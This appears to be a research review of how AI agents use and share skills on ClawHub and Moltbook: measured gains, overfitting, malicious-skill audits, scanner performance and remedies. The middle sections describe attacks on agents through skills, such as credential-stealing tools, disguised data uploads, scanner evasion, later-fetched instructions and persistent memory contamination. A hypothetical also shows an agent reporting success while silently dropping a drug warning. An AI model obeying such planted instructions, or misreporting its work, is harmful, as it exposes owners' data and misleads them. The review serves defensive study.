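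The OpenClaw results are also odd, since five quite different models all scored between 18.6% and 20.0% without skills. Something in that setup probably stopped most tasks from working, whatever the model. In the seven rows without a collapse, writing a skill after a first run changed the score by −2.1 to +3.5 points. Each task ran only once per condition, so most of these changes could be chance.

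A skill based on one run can overfit by preserving details that happened to be true of that run. Suppose an agent cleans a spreadsheet, saves the clean copy and works from that copy. In its summary, it might tell the next agent to open the clean copy and skip the check for missing values. But a fresh workspace has only the original spreadsheet, which still has missing values. Peng and colleagues describe this kind of failure, in which a skill carries over an incidental assumption or omits a necessary check.

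The test should have been easy, because the agents knew their grades and the second run repeated the same task. In practice, a physician's agent that learned from one newsletter would have to handle a different one the next day. The test could not measure how well a skill carries over to a new task, where overfitting would probably do more damage.

Two smaller checks also give reason for caution. On four tasks, an ordinary skill written beforehand raised the score by 4.1 points, while an empty skill raised it by 19.8, so chance or the change in instructions can affect the score more than the skill's content does. On another 12 tasks with OpenClaw and GPT-5.4 mini, writing and using skills roughly tripled the cost and slightly lowered the scores.

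Agents can write useful skills when those skills are tested. *SkillGen* (2026) describes a system that verifies the skills a model writes, and reports accuracy gains of 3.3 to 10.1 points on new examples for all eight agents it tested. This fits the view behind SkillClaw, although at least part of SkillClaw's gains may be luck. Repeated rewriting alone is less promising. *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (2026) reports that accuracy in an earlier four-round experiment rose at first and then fell.

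### Finding useful skills

All these tests measure what a skill does once someone has supplied it. An agent on a forum would first have to find a suitable skill, decide it is worth having, and install it or persuade the agent's owner to do so. It would then have to recognise when to load the skill. SkillsBench leaves out most of these steps because its agents have a small folder containing only skills chosen for the task.

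*How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) comes closer to an agent's real situation. The agents had to search a large collection of general-purpose skills, none tailored to the task. Claude passed 38.4% of the time, 3.0 percentage points more than without skills, but used a skill in only 16% of runs. With skills available, Kimi's pass rate fell from 21.8% to 19.8% and Qwen's from 20.5% to 19.7%. The paper suggests that weaker models are worse at ignoring irrelevant skills, though drops this small could also be noise.

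If Claude's whole 3.0-point gain came from the 16% of runs in which it used a skill, the average gain in those runs would be about 19 points (3.0 ÷ 0.16). In that case, skills can help when agents use them, but agents rarely use them.

In *Beyond Gain*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) found a larger benefit on 83 SkillsBench tasks. They used software to retrieve skills from a public collection and tested two Qwen models in two harnesses. The skills turned a failure into a pass in 13% of cases and a pass into a failure in 4%. Another 6% passed both with and without the skills, so the pass rate rose from about 10% to 19%. Some of the retrieved skills may have suited the tasks unusually well, since contributors to SkillsBench took skills from public repositories.

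An installed skill has less effect when the agent has to decide whether to open it. Wang and colleagues studied skill revisions on GitHub and tested rules that programmers had added to real skills, such as an instruction to run a particular command. When the researchers put the full revised skill in the context window, agents took the required action more often than with the old version. The gain was about half as large when agents saw only the skill's name and description and had to open it themselves.

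Dong, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SkillBuffBench*, have designed a test of this step. It will compare no skill, a hand-picked skill and a library that the agent must search for itself, which would give

share of the gain kept = [P(library) − P(no skill)] ÷ [P(hand-picked) − P(no skill)].

The researchers have not yet published results. Even this test will start with a skill library that someone has already installed. No study appears to have followed agents from reading a forum post, through choosing and installing a skill, to doing their owners' work better.

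### Whether better models need skills less

As models improve, they might learn during training what skills now teach them, so skills would help them less. Comparisons between large and small models give mixed results. *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* (2026) reports that smaller models in the Claude, GPT and Gemini families gained more from skills than larger ones. But in all three of Cheng and colleagues' harnesses, GPT-5.5 gained 3.5 to 8.4 points more than the much weaker Qwen3.5-27B.

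Both patterns would make sense if skills help most when a model can almost do a task but is missing one piece of the procedure. A skill would then be less useful to a much weaker model, which can't carry out the procedure, or to a much stronger one, which doesn't need the help.

The evidence from successive generations is limited. In an early version of SkillsBench, which *SoK* (2026) summarises, skills raised the average pass rate across seven configurations by 16.2 points, from a baseline of 24.3%. In the latest version, the gain is 16.6 points from a baseline of 33.9%. The gain did not shrink as the baseline rose, but the tasks and the mix of models changed between versions.

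Comparing successive models in the same harness, OpenHands, avoids that problem. The gain fell from 11.1 points with Claude Opus 4.7 to 8.4 with Opus 4.8, but it rose from 16.8 points with MiniMax M2.7 to 23.3 with M3. Each pass rate has a margin of error of about five or six points, so either change could be due to chance.

In the most direct test, Wang and colleagues compared older and newer releases in several model families, including Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.7 and 4.5, and measured how often each followed a newly added rule. They found no significant difference between generations in any of their 12 main comparisons, and any real difference is probably less than a fifth of the rule's average effect.

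Many of those rules name a file or command specific to one project, which general training would not supply. A future model may know how to turn a newsletter into a podcast without being given a skill, but it will still need to learn where its owner keeps the newsletters. These local facts may stay useful longer than general procedures, but they are the part of a skill least useful to other agents.

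Newer models may also use skill libraries less. In *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026), two GPT-6 models retrieved between 0.5 and 1.9 skills per prompt, while the older gpt-oss-120b retrieved 6.4 to 7.1. The older model also gained more from better management of the library. The newer models may have needed less help, or they may have missed skills they could have used.

A gain of zero is equally ambiguous. In an early version of SWE-Skills-Bench, 39 of 49 skills produced no gain. For 24 of them, the agent passed every task even without the skill, so it probably didn't need the skill. For the other 15, the agent failed some tasks at the same rate with and without the skill, so the skill hadn't given it the ability it lacked.

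In *Beyond Gain*, Wang and colleagues propose that a registry should retire a skill for a given model only when the model does well without it. When they applied this rule to SkillsBench with Qwen3.6-27B, deleting the 18 skills the model seemed not to need had no detectable effect, while deleting every skill lowered the score by 19.1 points. In their larger set of 1,251 public skills, the test gave different results across four models for 37% of the skills, so a registry would have to repeat it for each model its users run.

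## Whether bad lessons are filtered out

In late January 2026, the agent Eudaemon_0 published a Moltbook post titled "The supply chain attack nobody is talking about: skill.md is an unsigned binary". It publicised the early scan of ClawHub's 286 skills, in which another agent, Rufio, had found one that posed as a weather tool and stole keys. *Credential Stealer Found Hidden in ClawdHub Skill Library* (Specter, 2026) quotes Eudaemon_0's complaint that "most agents install skills without reading the source". The post received 7,909 upvotes and became the highest-scoring thread on Moltbook, according to the website Live in the Future.

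A binary is a program in the form a computer runs, which people can't easily read. Publishers often sign their programs so that a computer can check who released them and whether anyone has altered them since. The comparison between `SKILL.md` and a binary isn't exact, because `SKILL.md` is plain text that an owner could read. But an agent treats that text as instructions, often with access to the owner's files and accounts.

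Security researchers argue that shared skills are dangerous for the same reason they are useful. A podcast skill saves an agent work by giving it a stranger's procedure to follow, and the agent may follow a harmful procedure just as readily. An attack on ordinary software usually exploits a bug that a developer can fix, but a harmful skill doesn't need a bug because the agent is designed to follow written instructions.

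Harm is also hard to spot because skills mix text and code. *From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill for editing presentations that sends the finished file to a stranger. Its instructions mention only a routine backup and its script only uploads a file, so someone who read just one of them might see nothing wrong. Deleting such a skill may not end the problem, because harmful content in an agent's memory can influence later tasks long after its source is gone (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026, *Security of OpenClaw Agents*).

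Eudaemon's post is also evidence that agents can warn one another, and it wasn't the only warning. In Koi's *ClawHavoc*, an agent named Alex recounts asking its owner who was vetting the skills it installed. Alex and the owner, a security researcher, then audited all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones. *When Agents Talk* (2026), a study of early Moltbook by 10a Labs, sorted 4,943 heavily discussed posts by topic. The third-largest group, with 113 posts, was about malicious skills and trust in code.

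### Why the counts differ

Published estimates of how many skills are bad range from well under 1% to almost half, largely because they count different things. The security company Snyk got very different figures from one sample of 3,984 skills. Zhao and colleagues report that 1,467 of the skills (37%) had at least one security issue and 534 (13%) had a critical one. TechInformed's *OpenClaw adds VirusTotal scanning for ClawHub skills* gives 283 (7%) with critical flaws that exposed passwords or keys. Reviewers confirmed 76 (2%) as malicious, but *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) explains that they didn't have time to check every skill the detectors flagged, so 76 is a minimum.

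The strictest large study is *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The team collected 98,380 skills from two public directories in January. They counted a skill as malicious if it did something such as steal passwords, send out private data or override an agent's safety rules, and if the abuse appeared deliberate. Pattern searches and a language model flagged 4,287 skills as suspicious. The team ran each of these in an isolated environment stocked with fake passwords, and 762 behaved suspiciously. Two researchers reviewed those and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the collection. The true share is probably higher, because the team never ran the other 94,093 skills and stopped each test after 60 seconds.

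Zhao and colleagues examined a ClawHub snapshot from 20 April. Their program translates a skill's written instructions into simple code so it can follow data from the instructions into the scripts. It picked out 2,473 of 66,157 skills, and the team confirmed 627 of them after running the candidates and reviewing the results by hand.

A few publishers account for most of the malicious skills. One campaign produced 335 of the 341 that Koi reported, one actor produced 54% of those that Liu and colleagues confirmed, and two accounts produced 552 of the 627 that Zhao reported. The last column excludes these publishers' skills.

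| Audit | Skills examined | Malicious | Share | Share without the largest sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, January | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% | 0.07% |
| Koi, February | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% | 0.24% |
| Zhao and colleagues, April | 66,157 | 627 | 0.95% | 0.11% |

Without the mass uploads, the rates are fairly close, between about one in 400 and one in 1,400. The headline rates therefore depend mainly on how many copies a few people had uploaded by the day of the audit. One-off malicious skills are probably more common than the last column shows, because copies of a known attack are easier to find. *MalSkillBench* (2026) reports that 607 of 703 malicious skills from ClawHub used the same trick, so a scanner that recognised only that trick could do well on real examples.

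Studies that count weaknesses or unverified alerts report much higher rates. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) covers 31,132 skills, and its often-quoted figure of 26.1% is the share with a possible vulnerability, some of which may be honest mistakes. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports that marketplaces' own scanners flagged 46.8% of skills on ClawHub, 23% on Skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory.

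Most of these alarms are probably false. Even a good detector raises many false alarms when harmless skills vastly outnumber malicious ones. On a test set that was half malicious, about 80% of the skills flagged by Zhao's program were malicious. On ClawHub, the team confirmed only 25% of the program's flagged skills as malicious. Holzbauer and colleagues compared 2,887 flagged cases with the software projects the skills came from, and only 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious. That percentage is a share of flagged cases, although the paper's abstract can be read as giving a share of all skills. The comparison may also clear too many skills, since a malicious publisher can write a project description that matches the skill.

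### What ClawHub changed

At first, anyone with a week-old GitHub account could publish on ClawHub, according to *ASTELD* (2026). After the early attacks, OpenClaw brought in VirusTotal, a service that combines the results of dozens of antivirus programs and has a language model read each skill. ClawHub now approves a skill automatically if VirusTotal rates it harmless, adds a warning if it looks suspicious, and blocks downloads if it looks malicious. It rescans every active skill daily. OpenClaw warned in its announcement that scanning was "not a silver bullet", since a harmful instruction in ordinary language won't match a virus signature.

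ClawHub later added ClawScan, in which a language model evaluates the evidence and gives a final verdict. It also uses SkillSpector, an NVIDIA tool that looks for risky instructions and excessive powers.

The clean-up eventually removed most of the malicious skills that researchers had found. By 15 July, Zhao and colleagues could find only 23 of their 627 in the registry, and ClawHub had labelled all 23 as malicious or suspicious. But removal seems to have been slow. One account, hightower6eu, had published 354 of the 627, and *ASTELD* also attributes 354 skills in February's campaign to that account. If these are the same skills, they were still public more than two months after Koi exposed the campaign.

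New malicious skills also got through. Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found five that ClawHub had not blocked between February and May. Two stole information from Macs, one evaded the scanners, and two used people's agents to make money for the publisher. OpenClaw deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them. Unit 42 doesn't say how many skills it examined, so a failure rate can't be calculated from these examples.

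ClawHub's scanners seldom flag the same skills. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) covers 67,453 skills public on 31 May. ClawScan labelled 206 of them malicious and 25,504 suspicious. Only 468 skills were flagged by all three of the other scanners (VirusTotal, SkillSpector and a search for risky code patterns), while 82% of flagged skills were flagged by just one. Of the 206 skills ClawScan labelled malicious, VirusTotal flagged 150 and SkillSpector flagged 14.

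Koc and colleagues, who work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, argue that the tools detect different kinds of risk. That is plausible, because VirusTotal mainly looks for known malware and SkillSpector mainly examines a skill's instructions to an agent. But the comparison can't show which tool is right, because ClawScan uses the scanners' results in its verdict.

Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, compared the scanners with human judgement. Two reviewers assessed 180 skills without seeing the scanner results, and flagged any skill with a definite concern that a person should look into. For each scanner, the paper calculates

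sensitivity = skills flagged by both the scanner and the reviewers ÷ skills flagged by the reviewers.

The result was 61% for a scanner based on a language model, 25% for VirusTotal and 22% for the search for code patterns. The reviewers would have flagged about 24% of the skills that no scanner had flagged. Their standard was much broader than malice, and the sample came from just 276 skills whose files the team could match to an archive from March. Still, the absence of a warning is weak evidence that a skill is safe. Warnings may not help much either, because an owner who sees them on 38% of skills will probably start to ignore them.

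### Votes and objections

User ratings could fill some of these gaps, but ClawHub has very few. Xiong and Zhang report that 78% of its skills had no stars or comments in June, although the typical skill had 515 downloads.

Moltbook's votes are also a poor guide to whether advice is good. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 97.3% of comments had no upvotes. The 6.7 million comments received only 1,084 downvotes, or 0.016%. Of posts, 46% got at least one upvote, but downvotes came to only 0.6% of upvotes. On Reddit, 10% to 20% of votes are downvotes. An agent on Moltbook therefore can't tell from a score whether other agents rejected the advice or never noticed it, because the score is close to zero either way.

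Zerhoudi and colleagues also argue that votes don't reflect quality, because upvotes barely correlate with a post's length (0.063) or with whether it contains a link (0.018). This is weak evidence, since a longer post isn't necessarily a better one. Upvotes correlate more strongly with the number of comments (0.317), which suggests that votes partly follow attention.

The response to Eudaemon's post shows that votes can bring an important warning to the top. But the votes are attached to the post, so an agent that finds the weather skill by searching ClawHub won't see them.

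Agents can also object in the comments. Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, tested whether they do so more often when a post tells others to act. They made a list of cue words and phrases, such as "run", "use", "should" and "how to", and gave each post a score:

risk score = number of cues ÷ number of words.

Any post with a score above zero counted as action-inducing, and 7,173 of 39,026 posts (18.4%) did. The question "What should I call myself?" would count, as would sound advice to back up a memory file, so the measure doesn't detect danger or reliably detect instructions.

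Manik and Wang also used keywords to sort 5,712 comments. They counted phrases such as "good idea" as endorsements and words such as "unsafe" or "risky" as objections. Most comments fell into neither group, and endorsements outnumbered objections. Objections made up a larger share of the comments on action-inducing posts than on other posts. Manik and Wang call this difference significant but describe no statistical test.

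The finding suggests that agents sometimes caution one another, but the keyword search may count agreement as objection. Eudaemon's post urged agents to be careful, so a reply such as "Yes, installing unread skills is risky" would count as an objection even though it supports the post. The search would also miss a useful objection such as "That command deletes the originals," which contains none of the keywords. The archive that Manik and Wang used is also missing many comments, leaving about one for every seven posts.

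### Manipulation in ordinary discussions

*When Agents Talk* measures harmful content better than a word count would, because it uses a language model to classify posts by meaning. The model classified 228,684 posts from 28 January to 13 February.

| Type of post | Posts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative, such as false authority or urgency | 29,449 | 12.88% |
| Toxic, such as insults or harassment | 8,453 | 3.7% |
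| Malicious, such as scams or attempts to steal passwords | 3,378 | 1.48% |

Another 513 harmful posts had no type, which brings the total to 18.28%. This is close to Manik and Wang's 18.4% only by coincidence, as their figure also includes harmless advice.

10a Labs's figure for malicious posts, 1.48%, is its most reliable because a security specialist reviewed the posts in that group. Reviewers disagreed with the model most often about manipulation, and 10a Labs acknowledges that this category may be too broad. *Form Without Function* used similar categories and classed 17.3% of posts and comments as manipulative and 7.2% as malicious. It extended human labels to other texts with similar meanings, and no specialist reviewed its malicious group, so 1.48% is probably closer to the truth.

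A few accounts produced a large share of the harmful posts. On 31 January, two accounts that probably belonged to the same person published 7,179 posts of spam and manipulation, about 5,000 of them in a single minute. If the study counted all of these as harmful, they make up 17% of the harmful posts it found. Moltbook introduced a test for new posts soon afterwards, but people could still get past it.

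Harmful posts also appeared in ordinary discussions of tools and automation, where an agent would look for useful tips, so avoiding a few bad communities wouldn't protect it much. The study didn't measure whether any agent followed the harmful instructions. Zhang and colleagues' experiment suggests that few agents would save them unprompted, but an agent can also act on an instruction immediately, without saving it.

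### Honest mistakes

A skill can do damage even if its author meant well. Suppose a podcast skill uses a speech service that limits how much text it accepts, and the skill drops whatever doesn't fit. One morning, it drops a warning about a drug dose. The physician hears a fluent podcast and has no reason to suspect a problem. The agent reports success and recommends its method on Moltbook, and other agents repeat the recommendation because it is clear and detailed.

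None of ClawHub's scanners is designed to catch this kind of mistake. The skill contains no malware, reads only the newsletter it is supposed to, and roughly matches its description. The workflow template that led an agent to put files in the wrong folder could have passed the same checks. A human reviewer might also miss the skill's mistake unless they knew the subject or compared the podcast with the newsletter.

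Repetition can make a mistake more convincing, as it did for the small models that Hu and Qu tested. On a forum, ten agents that copied one tip can look like ten independent confirmations. If a skill's author later corrects an error, copies published under other names will still contain it.

Procedures also go out of date. In June, about 59% of ClawHub's skills had only ever had one version, though many were just a few months old, so this doesn't prove neglect. Files can also move or disappear quickly. Holzbauer and colleagues found that 21,800 skills listed in marketplaces were no longer in the projects the listings pointed to. An outdated procedure that still runs and gives a plausible but wrong result is worse than a missing file, which an agent will notice.

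No study appears to have checked a representative sample of Moltbook tips for accuracy. Honest mistakes are probably more common than malicious skills, because nobody has to intend them. Posts get almost no downvotes or disagreement, which suggests that other agents correct few of these mistakes in public.

### Which remedy catches which failure

The main remedies are review, signing, limits on what a skill can access, and testing before installation. Each works against different failures.

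| Failure | Review | Signing | Permission limits | Testing before installation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known malware | Often catches it | Identifies the publisher | Reduce the damage | Often catches it |
| Harmful instructions in ordinary language | Sometimes catches them | No help | Reduce the damage | Catches them if the test triggers them |
| A stranger alters a published skill | Only if someone reviews it again | Catches it | Reduce the damage | Only if someone repeats the test |
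| The skill fetches new instructions later | Can spot the link | No help | Can block the connection | Covers only that day's instructions |
| Wrong or outdated procedure | Only if the reviewer knows the subject | No help | Prevent some of the damage | Catches it if the right result is known |

Human review would be expensive but feasible. At ten minutes each, one person would need about 4,250 hours, or a little over two years of full-time work, to review the 25,504 skills that ClawScan labeled suspicious. A small team could finish in a few months, though it would also have to keep up with new skills and revisions. Reviewing only flagged skills would miss any harmful ones that the scanners hadn't flagged, so the team should also check a random sample of unflagged skills.

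When Koc and colleagues wrote their paper, signing skills was only a proposal on ClawHub. Signing would help most where a marketplace links to files on someone else's site. Holzbauer and colleagues found seven abandoned projects, containing 121 listed skills, that a stranger could have taken over. The stranger wouldn't have the original author's signing key, so a signature check would expose the change. But a signature doesn't show that a skill is good, and a malicious publisher can sign hundreds of them. It also doesn't cover instructions that a skill fetches later, such as Moltbook's checklist for visits.

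Permission limits are useful because they don't require anyone to recognise a bad skill first. The podcast skill needs the newsletter and a connection to a speech service. If it can't read other emails or contact any other site, malicious code hidden in it could steal little. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) argues that the intent behind a skill and what the skill can do are separate risks. It cites a study of 473 popular skills, most of which could carry out a malicious action under some configuration.

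However, many skills need broad powers to do their job. Xiong and Zhang found signs of at least one privileged ability in 85% of the skills they could read, most often running commands or using the network. Some harm also requires no unusual access. One skill that Unit 42 found gave financial advice and steered users towards links that earned its publisher a commission.

Of these remedies, only testing before installation directly checks whether a procedure works. Liu and colleagues' isolated environment with fake passwords is a good model for detecting theft, while SkillClaw's nightly trials are closer to a test of quality. The agent could test the podcast skill by converting ten old newsletters, turning the audio back into text and looking for missing passages. This would catch the dropped warning, which every security scanner would probably miss. The registry could run a general version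 of the test, but only the owner knows which newsletters, accounts and folders the skill will handle.
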